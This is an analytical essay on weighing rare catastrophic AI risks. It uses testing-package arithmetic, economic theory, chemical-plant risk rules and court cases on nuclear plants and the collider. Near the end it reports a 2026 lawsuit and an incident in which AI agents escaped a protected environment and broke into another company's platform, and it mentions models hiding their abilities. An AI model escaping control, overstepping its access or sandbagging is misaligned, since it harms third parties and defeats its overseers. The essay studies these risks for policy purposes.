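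A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a €100 billion loss has the same average loss as one with a 1 in a million chance of causing a €10 trillion loss. A million models of the first kind would cause about 100 catastrophes and a million of the second about one, for the same total of €10 trillion. That is the case for treating the two risks alike. But no society can repeat either risk a million times, and most could recover far more easily from a €100 billion loss than from a €10 trillion one.

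Economists often allow for this by assuming that an extra euro is worth four times as much to someone with half the income. Suppose the loss falls on an economy with an annual income of €20 trillion, a little more than the EU's. A €10 trillion loss then does twice as much harm per euro as a small one, while a €100 billion loss counts at almost its face value. Against the larger loss, package B is now worth €4.8 million instead of €2.4 million, which is more than its €3 million price. Package C is worth €3.2 million but costs €15 million.

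Two practical points favour less testing against the rarer catastrophe. If packages A and B both wrongly flag 1% of safe models, an alarm for the rarer catastrophe means only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster, compared with 1 in 200 for the more common one, so managers may ignore it, making the test useless. Any danger from the test itself is also more likely to outweigh the risk that the test removes.

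### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these calculations need a figure for the largest possible loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2008) worked out what happens when nobody has one, and called his result the dismal theorem. It can apply to any danger without a known limit. His short list of candidates included "runaway computer systems", though he found climate change more worrying.

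The argument starts with uncertainty about how much people will be able to consume in the future. Suppose that growth in consumption follows a bell curve. Economists must estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations, and the true curve may be much wider than their estimate. They therefore can't treat extremely bad outcomes as negligible, as they could if they knew the width. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a curve that is nearly the same in the middle but makes extreme outcomes much more likely. The chance of an outcome five standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 3.5 million if the width is known, but about 1 in 3,700 if it has been estimated from ten observations.

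The new curve has a fat tail, which means that probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes get worse. Economists usually assume that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people approach having nothing. Along the tail, this value grows exponentially, faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up nearly everything to protect the future. Collecting more data doesn't change the result, because any finite number of observations leaves some chance that the curve is very wide.

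Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption to avoid an infinite result, which would have implied giving up everything. He derived this minimum from the price a society would put on its own survival. That price is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The next table applies his formula to a catastrophe that would end civilisation, and shows the share of consumption people should be willing to give up to avoid it.

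| Chance of catastrophe | If survival is worth 100 times consumption | If survival is worth 1,000 times consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% |

### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, William Nordhaus (2010) objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption falls to zero. He thought the second condition led to absurd behaviour. People would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even if it were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. He argued that it would be more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

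He also looked for fat tails in economic history, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The size of these falls followed a power law, with an exponent of about 4 for all the disasters and between 2 and 3 for the worst. His simplified version of the theorem requires the measure of people's risk aversion to be at least one higher than this exponent. With an exponent of 3, it would have to be at least 4, but economists usually assume about 2.

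The historical evidence is less reassuring about AI than about recessions. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused many of the worst falls, and the affected countries could still trade with others and receive aid. Because the record contains no worldwide collapse, we can't use it to estimate how likely one is.

Robert Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, also proposed a cap on the value of extra consumption. With a cap, the expected benefit of prevention is finite even if the tail is fat, and a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman had already answered this kind of proposal in his original article, arguing that a cap replaces infinity with a number that may still be enormous and that depends on where the cap is set. He added in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that Nordhaus used the same assumption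 about consumption in his own climate models, so if it failed at the extremes, Nordhaus's results were fragile too.

### Where to cap the loss

How much the cap matters depends on how quickly larger losses become less likely. Suppose the example model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of at least €100 billion, and losses above the cap count as equal to it. The expected loss is then as follows.

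| A loss ten times larger is | Cap of €10 trillion | Cap of €100 trillion | Cap of €1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times less likely | €20 million | €20 million | €20 million |
| 10 times less likely | €56 million | €79 million | €102 million |
| About 3 times less likely | €190 million | €620 million | €2 billion |

Package C removes 16% of the expected loss, so it is worth €15 million only if that loss is above about €94 million. The loss is below that threshold throughout the first row and above it throughout the last. In the middle row, the package becomes worth buying when the cap rises from one year of the world's output to about ten years.

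Nordhaus suggested a way to tell which kind of case one is in. Engineers might first design buildings for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then for the worst in 1,000 and in 10,000. If the design hardly changes, they can safely ignore still rarer earthquakes. A developer can do the same by raising the cap in steps and checking whether its choice of tests changes. It would still have to guess how fast the probabilities fall, but it would know whether that guess affects which tests it should run.

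He also pointed out that the worst outcomes matter to a decision only if it can affect them. If the largest losses would come from a danger that none of the three packages could detect, they are no reason to buy any of them, though they may be a reason to delay the release or pay for research into better tests.

### Pascal's mugging

If enormous losses count in full, anyone can win an argument by describing a larger loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrated this with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. As the EA Forum retells it, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) rewrites it as a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by offering him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return. If Pascal thinks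 there is even a 1 in a quadrillion chance that the man can deliver, the offer has an expected value of 1,000 happy days, which is worth far more than the wallet.

Someone could try the same trick on an AI regulator without appealing to magic. A person who wants package C might say that the model could destroy all future human life. If officials find this a thousand times less plausible than an ordinary disaster, the claimant can name a loss a million times larger. The developer could reply that the model has a tiny chance of saving just as many lives if it goes on sale tomorrow. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a more plausible mugging, in which a man in a pub asks for a pint and argues from reasonable beliefs about the distant future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will change it.

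Doubt about one's own estimates offers some protection against giving too much weight to a tiny chance of an enormous loss. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises Pascal to consider that he may be wrong about his expected utilities. Nobody can tell a 1 in a quadrillion chance from one a hundred times smaller, so a decision that depends on the difference has no real basis.

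The example model differs from the mugger's case because a 1 in 10,000 chance is within the range that people insure against, and experts can explain how the harm would come about. Even a 1 in a million chance is a billion times more likely than 1 in a quadrillion. The lack of evidence for the mugger's claim is a better reason to reject it than its low probability. EU judges similarly excluded purely hypothetical risks without naming a minimum probability.

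### Ignoring probabilities below a floor

A simpler defence is to treat every probability below some floor as zero. Officials could then reject the mugger without discussing his claim, and a developer would know when it could stop testing. Weitzman considered such floors "arbitrary and problematic", particularly when people use them to discard estimates for being imprecise.

The main objection is that a developer can divide a risk until every part falls below the floor. Suppose the floor is 1 in 100,000 and the total risk is 1 in 10,000. If the developer lists 20 ways the model could cause a catastrophe, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance, it can ignore all of them. It could also divide the risk by time. If the model will be in use for two years, the risk in any one month is only about 1 in 240,000.

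Someone has to choose which risks to add together before comparing them with the floor, and that choice can matter as much as the level of the floor. The regulator could use the total risk from each model, over its whole life and all routes to harm. The developer might then split the model into several specialised versions, so the regulator would have to add those together as well. Ten companies could also each stay below the floor while their combined risk was well above it. But if the regulator adds up enough activities, the total will exceed any floor, and the floor will exclude nothing.

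A floor also creates a jump in how risks are counted. With a floor of 1 in a million and a possible loss of €10 trillion, a risk just above the floor has an expected loss of about €10 million, while one just below is counted as zero. A developer near the line would have a strong reason to argue for a slightly lower estimate, and no available test could show that the estimate was wrong. If a regulator wants a floor, it would do better to use it for deciding which risks to study first, and to require the developer to explain how it grouped them.

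### How British and Dutch regulators weigh mass deaths

Regulators of chemical plants have had to set numerical limits on the risk of rare, large accidents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Below that frequency, the operator must still reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

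HSE's guidance *COMAH Safety Reports*, for sites that handle large amounts of dangerous substances, quotes advice that a judgment about gross disproportion should reflect the chance of many people dying at once. But according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, inspectors do not currently enforce improvements justified only by that chance. They look to operators to make the cheaper ones voluntarily.

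The Netherlands used a much steeper scale, which it called group risk. NIPV's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, from the Dutch institute for public safety, defines this as the yearly chance that a group of people die together in an accident with dangerous substances. The limit was a guide value for officials rather than a strict legal norm. For a fixed site it was:

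**highest yearly chance of N or more deaths = 1 ÷ (1,000 × N²)**

The highest acceptable chance of an accident was 1 in 100,000 a year if it killed 10 people and 1 in 10 million a year if it killed 100, so ten times as many deaths required a probability 100 times lower.

To apply these limits to the example, suppose each death counts as a loss of €10 million, so €100 billion represents 10,000 deaths and €10 trillion represents a million. HSE's criterion sets the same limit for every accident with 50 or more deaths. The table lowers that limit in proportion to the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a tenth as likely.

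| Deaths in one event | British line, extended in proportion | Dutch guide value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 1 quadrillion a year |

If the model is in use for two years, the central estimate of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 20,000 a year. That is within HSE's actual limit, so the test would be gross disproportion. Under that test, package B is required, and whether package C is required depends on the factor chosen.

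The risk of 10,000 deaths is 50 times higher than the extended British line allows. A developer that withheld every model with a bad result could bring the risk down to the line with tests that missed only 1 dangerous case in 50. Packages A, B and C together miss 15 in 50, so the developer would need much better tests or stronger safeguards.

On the Dutch scale, the same risk is 5 million times too high. To meet the limit, the tests could miss at most 1 dangerous case in 5 million. By the rule of three, researchers could show this only by planting dangers in about 15 million models and finding all of them. Nobody could do this, so a strict limit of this kind would in effect ban the model, however much the developer spent on testing.

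The Dutch scale also implies that equal expected losses do not deserve equal effort. A loss 100 times larger must be 10,000 times less likely, so it counts 100 times as much at the same expected loss. Package C would then be worth €160 million against a 1 in a million chance of losing €10 trillion. The economists' assumption about the value of an extra euro only doubled the weight of that loss. Most people would probably accept some extra weight for a disaster that overwhelms hospitals and governments, but a factor of 100 is hard to justify for testing when the same money could prevent more deaths elsewhere.

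A new Dutch planning law, in force since January 2024, replaces the group risk calculation with zones around a site for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. The engineering firm Witteveen+Bos, in *Environment and Planning Act*, calls the old measure abstract and difficult for citizens and administrators to understand. The change resembles the move from risk estimates to capability thresholds in AI, because officials can check whether a building is inside a zone without agreeing on a probability. The province of South Holland still compares certain building plans with the old measure's guide value, according to its *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024).

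### How much spending on AI risk could be justified?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the dollar values normally placed on human life to the risk that AI kills everyone. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of national income per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. Most versions of his fuller model justify spending at least 1% a year, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

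The best level of spending depends heavily on the assumptions. Klement's investment newsletter, *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, reports several scenarios from the paper. The best level is 8.3% of GDP if the risk is half as large as first assumed, 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% if future generations count. The least certain assumption is how much risk each dollar removes, because nobody has measured it.

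Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Scaling that up gives about 13% of one year's GDP for a 1% risk, far less than the $100,000 per person that the value of a life implies for the same risk. The comparison supports large spending on AI risk but does not confirm the higher figure.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion from standard cost-benefit analysis, which they say justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They warn against basing the case on the value of all future generations, because that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and democratic governments could not adopt it. Their position avoids much of the problem of Pascal's mugging, because the number of people now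 alive limits the loss.

None of these estimates shows that a particular test is worth buying. One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, which would pay for thousands of studies like package C, but many of them could be useless. The same values can, however, help judge whether to test a single model. Suppose the feared catastrophe would kill everyone in the United States and package C would catch a further 20% of dangerous cases, as before. The package would then be worth its price if the chance of that catastrophe were above roughly 1 in 30 million.

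At stakes like these, the price of the test hardly matters. If package C itself had a 1 in a million chance of causing the catastrophe, that risk would be a much stronger reason to reject it than its cost. The developer should then spend money on making the test safer and more likely to detect the danger before debating whether €15 million is too much.

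## How courts have treated remote catastrophes

Judges have been deciding disputes about very unlikely, very large harms since the 1970s, mostly over nuclear power stations. They have had no agreed theory of how much a small chance of disaster should count, and the experts before them have often disagreed about how likely the disaster was.

Most of the American cases concern the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them but doesn't forbid harmful decisions. Agencies may leave out effects that are "remote and speculative", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has often argued that a particular disaster fits that description.

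In an early case, opponents of a reactor pointed to the enormous damage that the worst class of accident could do, and accused the regulator of considering only how unlikely such an accident was. The judges, whose opinion appears in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), refused to equate risk with either damage or probability alone, but found the regulator's general discussion of both adequate.

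### Severe accidents at Limerick

The Limerick nuclear plant is in a densely populated area near Philadelphia. A local group, Limerick Ecology Action, wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider extra equipment that would limit the harm if the reactor core melted. The NRC refused, relying on a policy statement that existing plants were safe enough without it.

In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a policy statement could not replace careful study of the alternatives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had never found the risk of a severe accident to be remote and speculative. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, the judges declined to make that finding for the agency and sent the matter back.

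The group lost on sabotage, which the NRC had also left out. The NRC said nobody could usefully quantify the risk, and the group had not offered a method.

The part of the case on accidents supports the cost-benefit reading. The extra equipment resembles packages B and C in the example because it is a further precaution with a price and an uncertain benefit. The NRC had to examine it before rejecting it. The part on sabotage goes against the precautionary reading, since the lack of a number became a reason to do no analysis.

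The NRC's staff completed the missing study later that year and found no significant new information that affected the plant's licensing. The court had not defined "remote and speculative", so the NRC's commissioners asked their staff to explore possible definitions.

### Earthquakes at Diablo Canyon

The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant is on the California coast, a few miles from a fault that geologists identified after construction had begun. The local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider how an earthquake would complicate an evacuation during a nuclear accident, since it might block roads and knock out telephones.

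The NRC refused, reasoning that the plant could withstand any earthquake up to a specified strength, that stronger ones were extremely unlikely, and that an unrelated accident was very unlikely to coincide with an earthquake. In 1986 a divided D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld this decision and left the judgment about probability to the NRC.

The argument about coincidence depends on the two events being independent. Suppose a serious release happens once in 100,000 years and a damaging earthquake once in 100 years. If the two are unrelated, the chance of a release in the same week as an earthquake is about 1 in 500 million a year. But if even 1 in 10,000 such earthquakes causes a release, the chance rises to 1 in a million a year, about 500 times higher. The NRC answered that the plant's design made this kind of earthquake damage very unlikely.

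This ruling comes closest to the capability-threshold reading. The NRC relied on engineering up to the design limit and treated the danger beyond it as too unlikely to plan for. A developer reasons similarly when it does no further tests on a model below its threshold, and in both cases the reasoning depends on the limit being set correctly. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami larger than the plant was designed for caused a nuclear accident and damaged the roads people needed to escape. That doesn't prove that the NRC was wrong about California, but it shows that such a combination can occur.

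The same group won a different case about earthquakes that year. Diablo Canyon's owner wanted to store more used fuel in new freestanding racks, and the NRC allowed this before holding a hearing because it saw no significant hazard. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1987), the court held that the NRC's own regulations required a hearing first whenever a change created the possibility of a new kind of accident. The new racks did, because an earthquake could increase the risk of a nuclear reaction in the stored fuel. The group didn't have to show that such an accident was likely.

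For an AI developer, the equivalent rule would require a new assessment whenever a new tool or ability opens a new route to harm, however small the estimated risk. The Code of Practice has a comparable rule, which excludes models with a materially different route to harm from its exemption for similar models.

### A terrorist attack nobody could quantify

The NRC later approved another storage site for used fuel at Diablo Canyon without studying the effects of a terrorist attack. Quimbee's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a summary for law students, explains that the NRC considered an attack too remote and speculative and also argued that it need not study a risk that nobody could quantify.

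In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected these arguments in an opinion by Judge Thomas. The NRC had also argued that the link between licensing a site and an attack on it was too weak to require study. According to the Department of Justice's brief in the case, *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, the court answered that the right question was whether attacks were "remote and highly speculative". The NRC had tightened security at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, so it could hardly say that the danger was too speculative to discuss. The judges did not require a numerical probability, and the NRC could study the likely methods of attack, the site's weak points and the possible damage without one.

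This is the American ruling that best supports the precautionary reading. A developer would contradict itself in the same way if it bought expensive protection against the misuse of its model but refused to test for misuse because it considered the risk conjecture.

After the group's victory, the NRC prepared a supplementary assessment. The group challenged the assessment, but Thomas (2011), again writing for the court in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*, rejected the challenge.

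The Third Circuit also disagreed with the Ninth. In 2009 it let the NRC extend the licence of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey without studying the effects of an attack from the air. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009), which criticises the decision, reports that the judges thought those effects too speculative and remote to count as caused by the licence.

The disagreement matters for AI because many of the feared catastrophes also require a human attacker. A developer could cite the Third Circuit and argue that the person who builds a biological weapon is responsible for it. The reply is that the test is meant to measure how much the model would help that person. If an uplift study showed that most novices failed without the model and succeeded with it, release would be much more closely linked to the harm than renewing a licence is to an air attack.

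### Probability and consequence together

Because the United States has no permanent store for used nuclear fuel, power stations have kept it on site for decades longer than planned and packed it more tightly into pools (D.C. Circuit, 2012). In 2010 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission updated a rule that let it license reactors without examining this problem each time. Four states, an Indian community and several environmental groups challenged the update.

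In *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the D.C. Circuit found that the NRC had inadequately studied the risks of storing spent nuclear fuel. The NRC had assumed that a permanent store would be available when needed, without examining what would happen if one never was. It had also examined the likelihood of a fire in a storage pool but not the consequences. According to Courthouse News, the judges held that an agency must examine the consequences of a risk unless its probability is effectively zero.

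This principle supports the cost-benefit reading's arithmetic. Suppose the developer in the example adopts the lowest expert estimate, 1 in a million, and calls the danger negligible. Under the approach in *New York*, the developer would still have to consider the size of the loss. If that loss is €10 trillion, package A is worth its price even at 1 in a million, so the low probability alone would not justify skipping it.

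But the court didn't tell the NRC what to do if the expected harm was large. The NRC stopped issuing final licences that depended on the rule for about two years while it carried out a general study of storage. The D.C. Circuit (2016) then upheld its work. A ruling that only requires better analysis can still be expensive for whoever neglected that analysis. For a developer whose model would earn €1 billion a year, a two-year stop would postpone €2 billion of revenue, more than 100 times the price of package C.

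American judges may now be less willing to reject an agency's review for neglecting a remote disaster. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court told courts to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and depth of environmental reviews. An agency that ignored a disaster altogether could still lose, but one that had considered it briefly would have a stronger defence than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had in 2012.

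### Kalkar and residual risk

German judges considered remote catastrophes under the constitutional rights to life and health. In 1972 the authorities granted a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. This type of reactor is designed to produce more fuel than it uses and is cooled with liquid sodium, which burns in air. A farmer who lived nearby sued, and a court in Münster asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether parliament could leave the approval of such a technology to officials acting under a general law.

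The Constitutional Court upheld the law in August 1978, but read it strictly. Officials could license a reactor only if the best current science showed that serious damage was practically excluded. If a precaution was scientifically necessary but engineers could not yet build it, officials had to refuse the licence. The judges also held that a nuclear accident would be so severe that even a remote probability of one triggered the state's duty to protect people.

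The German court required protection up to the limits of "practical reason", not absolute safety. Estimates of future harm rest on past events and simulations, which cannot give complete certainty, so a law that required certainty would forbid almost every technology. German lawyers call the uncertainty beyond the limits of practical reason "residual risk", and the court held that all citizens must bear it as part of living in society.

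Kalkar supports the precautionary reading and gives it a stopping point it otherwise lacks. It gives little support to cost-benefit analysis, because cost did not justify omitting a necessary precaution. If a regulator applied the same standard to the example, the developer could not call a danger "residual" when package C could find it and the developer had chosen not to pay for that package.

It is less clear how a court would treat the 30% of dangerous cases that package C misses. If experts judged after clean results that a catastrophe was practically excluded, the remaining chance would be residual risk. If they still thought the chance was about 1 in 33,000, a German judge might call this a known danger and say the model should not be released. The court gave no probability at which a danger becomes practically excluded. It considered the law's vague wording an advantage because the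 standard would rise as scientists learned more.

The court did not find that the Kalkar reactor was safe. The builders finished it in the 1980s, but the state government withheld the final approval, and the project ended in 1991.

### The end of the world in court

In litigation over the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, the possible loss was larger, but there was less reason to expect it. A few critics feared that the collider would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied with the series of independent arguments that Ord and colleagues admired.

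A German woman living in Switzerland asked the Constitutional Court to make her government act against the experiments. In February 2010 the court refused to take up her complaint. As in Kalkar, it accepted that the state must protect people's lives, but it required her first to explain coherently how the harm could happen. General distrust of the laws of physics was not enough, and she had to address the scientific arguments against her. The court held her to this however large the feared loss, because otherwise anyone could stop any research by predicting a terrible enough result.

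This is the same limit as the bar on purely hypothetical risks in the Pfizer case, applied to the largest loss there could be.

In the United States, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the Department of Energy in 2008, claiming that the department had to complete an environmental study before the collider started. A federal judge in Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* without deciding whether the machine was dangerous. The American government had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, and did not control the project, so NEPA did not apply. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, holding that Wagner had shown only a speculative fear of harm and that an American study could not have prevented the harm because CERN ran the collider.

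The second point has a parallel in testing. If a developer cannot control a competitor's equally dangerous model, a court may decide that ordering the developer to run package C would not protect the people seeking the order.

### How to judge a claim you cannot check

No judge in these cases examined the physics. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson, an American law professor, asked what a judge should have done. Ordinary methods fail in such a dispute. A judge cannot follow the mathematics, and nearly everyone who can is a physicist with some professional interest in the experiment. Weighing the harms doesn't help either, because even an absurdly small probability of the end of the world seems to outweigh any number of discoveries.

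Johnson proposed that the judge examine the people and the work behind the safety argument. A court can find out whether the underlying theory is settled, whether the calculations contain mistakes, whether the reviewers' careers depend on the project, and whether the organisation treats doubt as disloyalty. Judges routinely ask similar questions about doctors and engineers.

Physicists first said that the Large Hadron Collider would not have enough energy to create black holes. When new theories suggested that it might, they argued that the black holes would evaporate, and later added evidence from dense stars. Most members of the group that wrote the main safety report in 2008 worked at CERN. None of this shows that the safety conclusion was wrong. A revised argument may be better, and the later evidence strengthened the case for safety. But the history gives a judge some idea of how often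 confident experts in the field have had to change their reasons. This is similar to what Ord and colleagues include in their calculation as the chance that an argument is flawed.

The method would suit AI even better. A judge who could not tell whether a model had hidden its abilities could still ask whether the developer had changed its threshold after seeing a score, who had chosen the tests, and whether outside reviewers could publish freely. But careful and independent people can still be wrong, and a careless company may happen to have a harmless model. A court can use Johnson's questions to decide how far to trust a risk estimate, but not to produce a better one.

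### Standards without numbers

None of these courts set a figure for an acceptable chance of catastrophe. They used phrases such as "remote and speculative", "effectively zero" and "practically excluded", which could mean 1 in 10,000 to one judge and 1 in a billion to another. This restraint is reasonable because judges decide one dispute at a time, and a figure chosen for a fuel pool might be absurd for a laboratory. Parliaments and regulators also have a better claim than judges to decide how much danger the public should accept.

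The courts were more willing to order an agency to study a risk. The NRC had to study accident-mitigation equipment at Limerick, terrorism at Diablo Canyon and spent-fuel pool fires at plants nationwide. It completed all three studies without abandoning the plant, the storage site or the rule. Even if the rulings led only to more paperwork, nobody knew beforehand that they would, and each study gave opponents something specific to dispute.

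People who asked for such a study generally did better than people who tried to stop a project. A plausible mechanism for the harm also helped. Everyone agreed that reactor cores can melt and that terrorists exist, but the collider's critics could not persuade judges that the black holes they feared would last long enough to do damage.

### When the defendant is a private company

These decisions mostly restrain governments. NEPA applies to federal agencies, and no American agency licenses frontier models, so nobody could use *Limerick* to force a developer to run package B. *Kalkar* concerns what the state may permit. In the EU, a developer could go to court to challenge a demand from the AI Office, and the cases on precaution would be more directly relevant there.

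American judges have stopped companies from creating a danger before anyone was hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), villagers in Illinois sued the owner of a hazardous-waste site above an abandoned coal mine, arguing that the ground would sink and let the chemicals escape. The company had state permits, but the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste because serious harm was highly probable. One judge added that if the possible harm is severe enough, a smaller probability should justify such an order. He gave no figure, and a 1 in 10,000 chance is far lower than the probability the villagers had shown.

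Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, are seeking a much broader order. On 12 November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a state court in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with the health or comfort of the whole community.

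According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups call five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

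The case is at its earliest stage. The day after the groups filed it, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

The groups have better evidence than the collider's critics had. They cite real incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and broke into another company's platform. They also quote the defendants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. After these statements, Anthropic will find it hard to argue that the danger is purely hypothetical.

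Amodei's figure covers the future of AI in general, so a judge could not use it as the probability that one more model would cause a disaster. The incidents show that developers lose control of their agents, but the damage so far has been small compared with the losses the groups fear.

The groups say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This probably matters because the California statute requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and the state's highest court accepted in 2023 that an organisation's diverted resources can count as such a loss. The groups may therefore get past the kind of obstacle that ended Wagner's case in federal court.

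The order the nonprofits want is harder to reconcile with the earlier decisions. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the order would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the complaint. This sets the capability threshold at the current frontier, regardless of whether the next model has dangerous capabilities, so a developer that ran packages A, B and C and got clean results would still have to stop.

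Two government requests are narrower. Florida has a pending motion asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Florida's request is closer to what courts ordered in the nuclear cases, because a developer could satisfy it by letting outsiders examine its work. The eight states' condition may be impossible to meet, since there is no settled way to prove that a model is aligned.

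### What a developer's records would show

In a negligence case, a court would judge the developer's decision, and only after someone had suffered harm. The judge could not simply send the matter back for more study, but would have to decide, as in *Bolton v Stone* and *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, whether a careful person would have ignored the risk.

Judges trusted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) over earthquakes, but they should be slower to accept a developer's word that a combination of events is too unlikely to test for. Congress made the NRC responsible for public safety, whereas a developer earns money from the release it is assessing.

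The demand for analysis carries over more easily. Suppose two developers both run package A and stop there. One has recorded the experts' range of estimates, compared package B's €3 million price with its €2.4 million value, and explained why it gave the highest estimate little weight. The other has written only that the risk is remote. A judge can see how the first developer reached its decision and where it might have gone wrong. The second, like the NRC at Limerick, dismissed a danger it had never examined.

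Good records would not necessarily save the first developer, because a judge might still decide that it should have run package B.

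## Who must prove safety and who checks the judgment

If a judge has read a developer's records and still finds the experts on both sides equally convincing, the side that had to prove the disputed point loses. Lawyers call the duty to prove a point the burden of proof, which is separate from the burden of running a test. It matters more for tail risks than for most other risks because there is so little evidence about them.

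The standard of proof matters too. In an ordinary civil case, the party with the burden must show that its claim is more likely true than false, which treats mistakes in either direction as equally bad. In the example, a needless four-week delay might postpone €77 million of revenue, while a wrongful release could cost €100 billion. If the delay were certain to prevent the catastrophe, it would be worth imposing at any probability above about 1 in 1,300. A regulator who had to prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not could impose the delay only at a probability above 1 in 2, about 650 times higher.

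Lawmakers can avoid this by changing what the party must prove. An official may be able to show that a model probably poses a risk above a set level, even if nobody can show that the model will probably hurt anyone.

The next table compares four ways of assigning the burden of proof for the example model after package A, when the score is just below the threshold and the experts still disagree.

| Who must prove what | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
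|---|---|
| After a disaster, an injured person proves that the developer was careless | The developer releases the model, and the victims may get nothing |
| A regulator justifies its demand for a test | The developer runs package B, because the doubt is itself a good reason for the test |
| Before release, the provider shows that the risk is acceptable | The model stays off the market |
| A government shows a court that the danger is imminent | The developer releases the model |

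The AI Act mostly makes the regulator justify its demands. The Code of Practice also requires the provider to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. But the provider itself decides whether the risk is acceptable and doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval.

### What an injured person would have to prove

Suppose the catastrophe happens after the developer stopped at package A, and a court finds that skipping package B was careless under the Hand formula or some other standard. The victims still have to show that package B would probably have prevented their losses.

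Package B would catch 37.5% of the dangerous cases that package A misses. If a fix works four times in five, package B would have had a 30% chance of preventing the disaster. Victims must ordinarily show that the skipped testing would more likely than not have prevented the harm, so they lose even though the developer was careless. Packages B and C together would have had a 50% chance, which still falls short. This oddly protects developers, because the less reliable a test is, the harder it is to win a lawsuit about skipping it.

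Courts could soften the rule. Many American states let patients recover damages for the lost chance of a cure, and a judge taking the same approach here might award the victims 30% of their losses. Many courts also let a jury infer a defect when a product fails in a way that sound products don't. They could similarly let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

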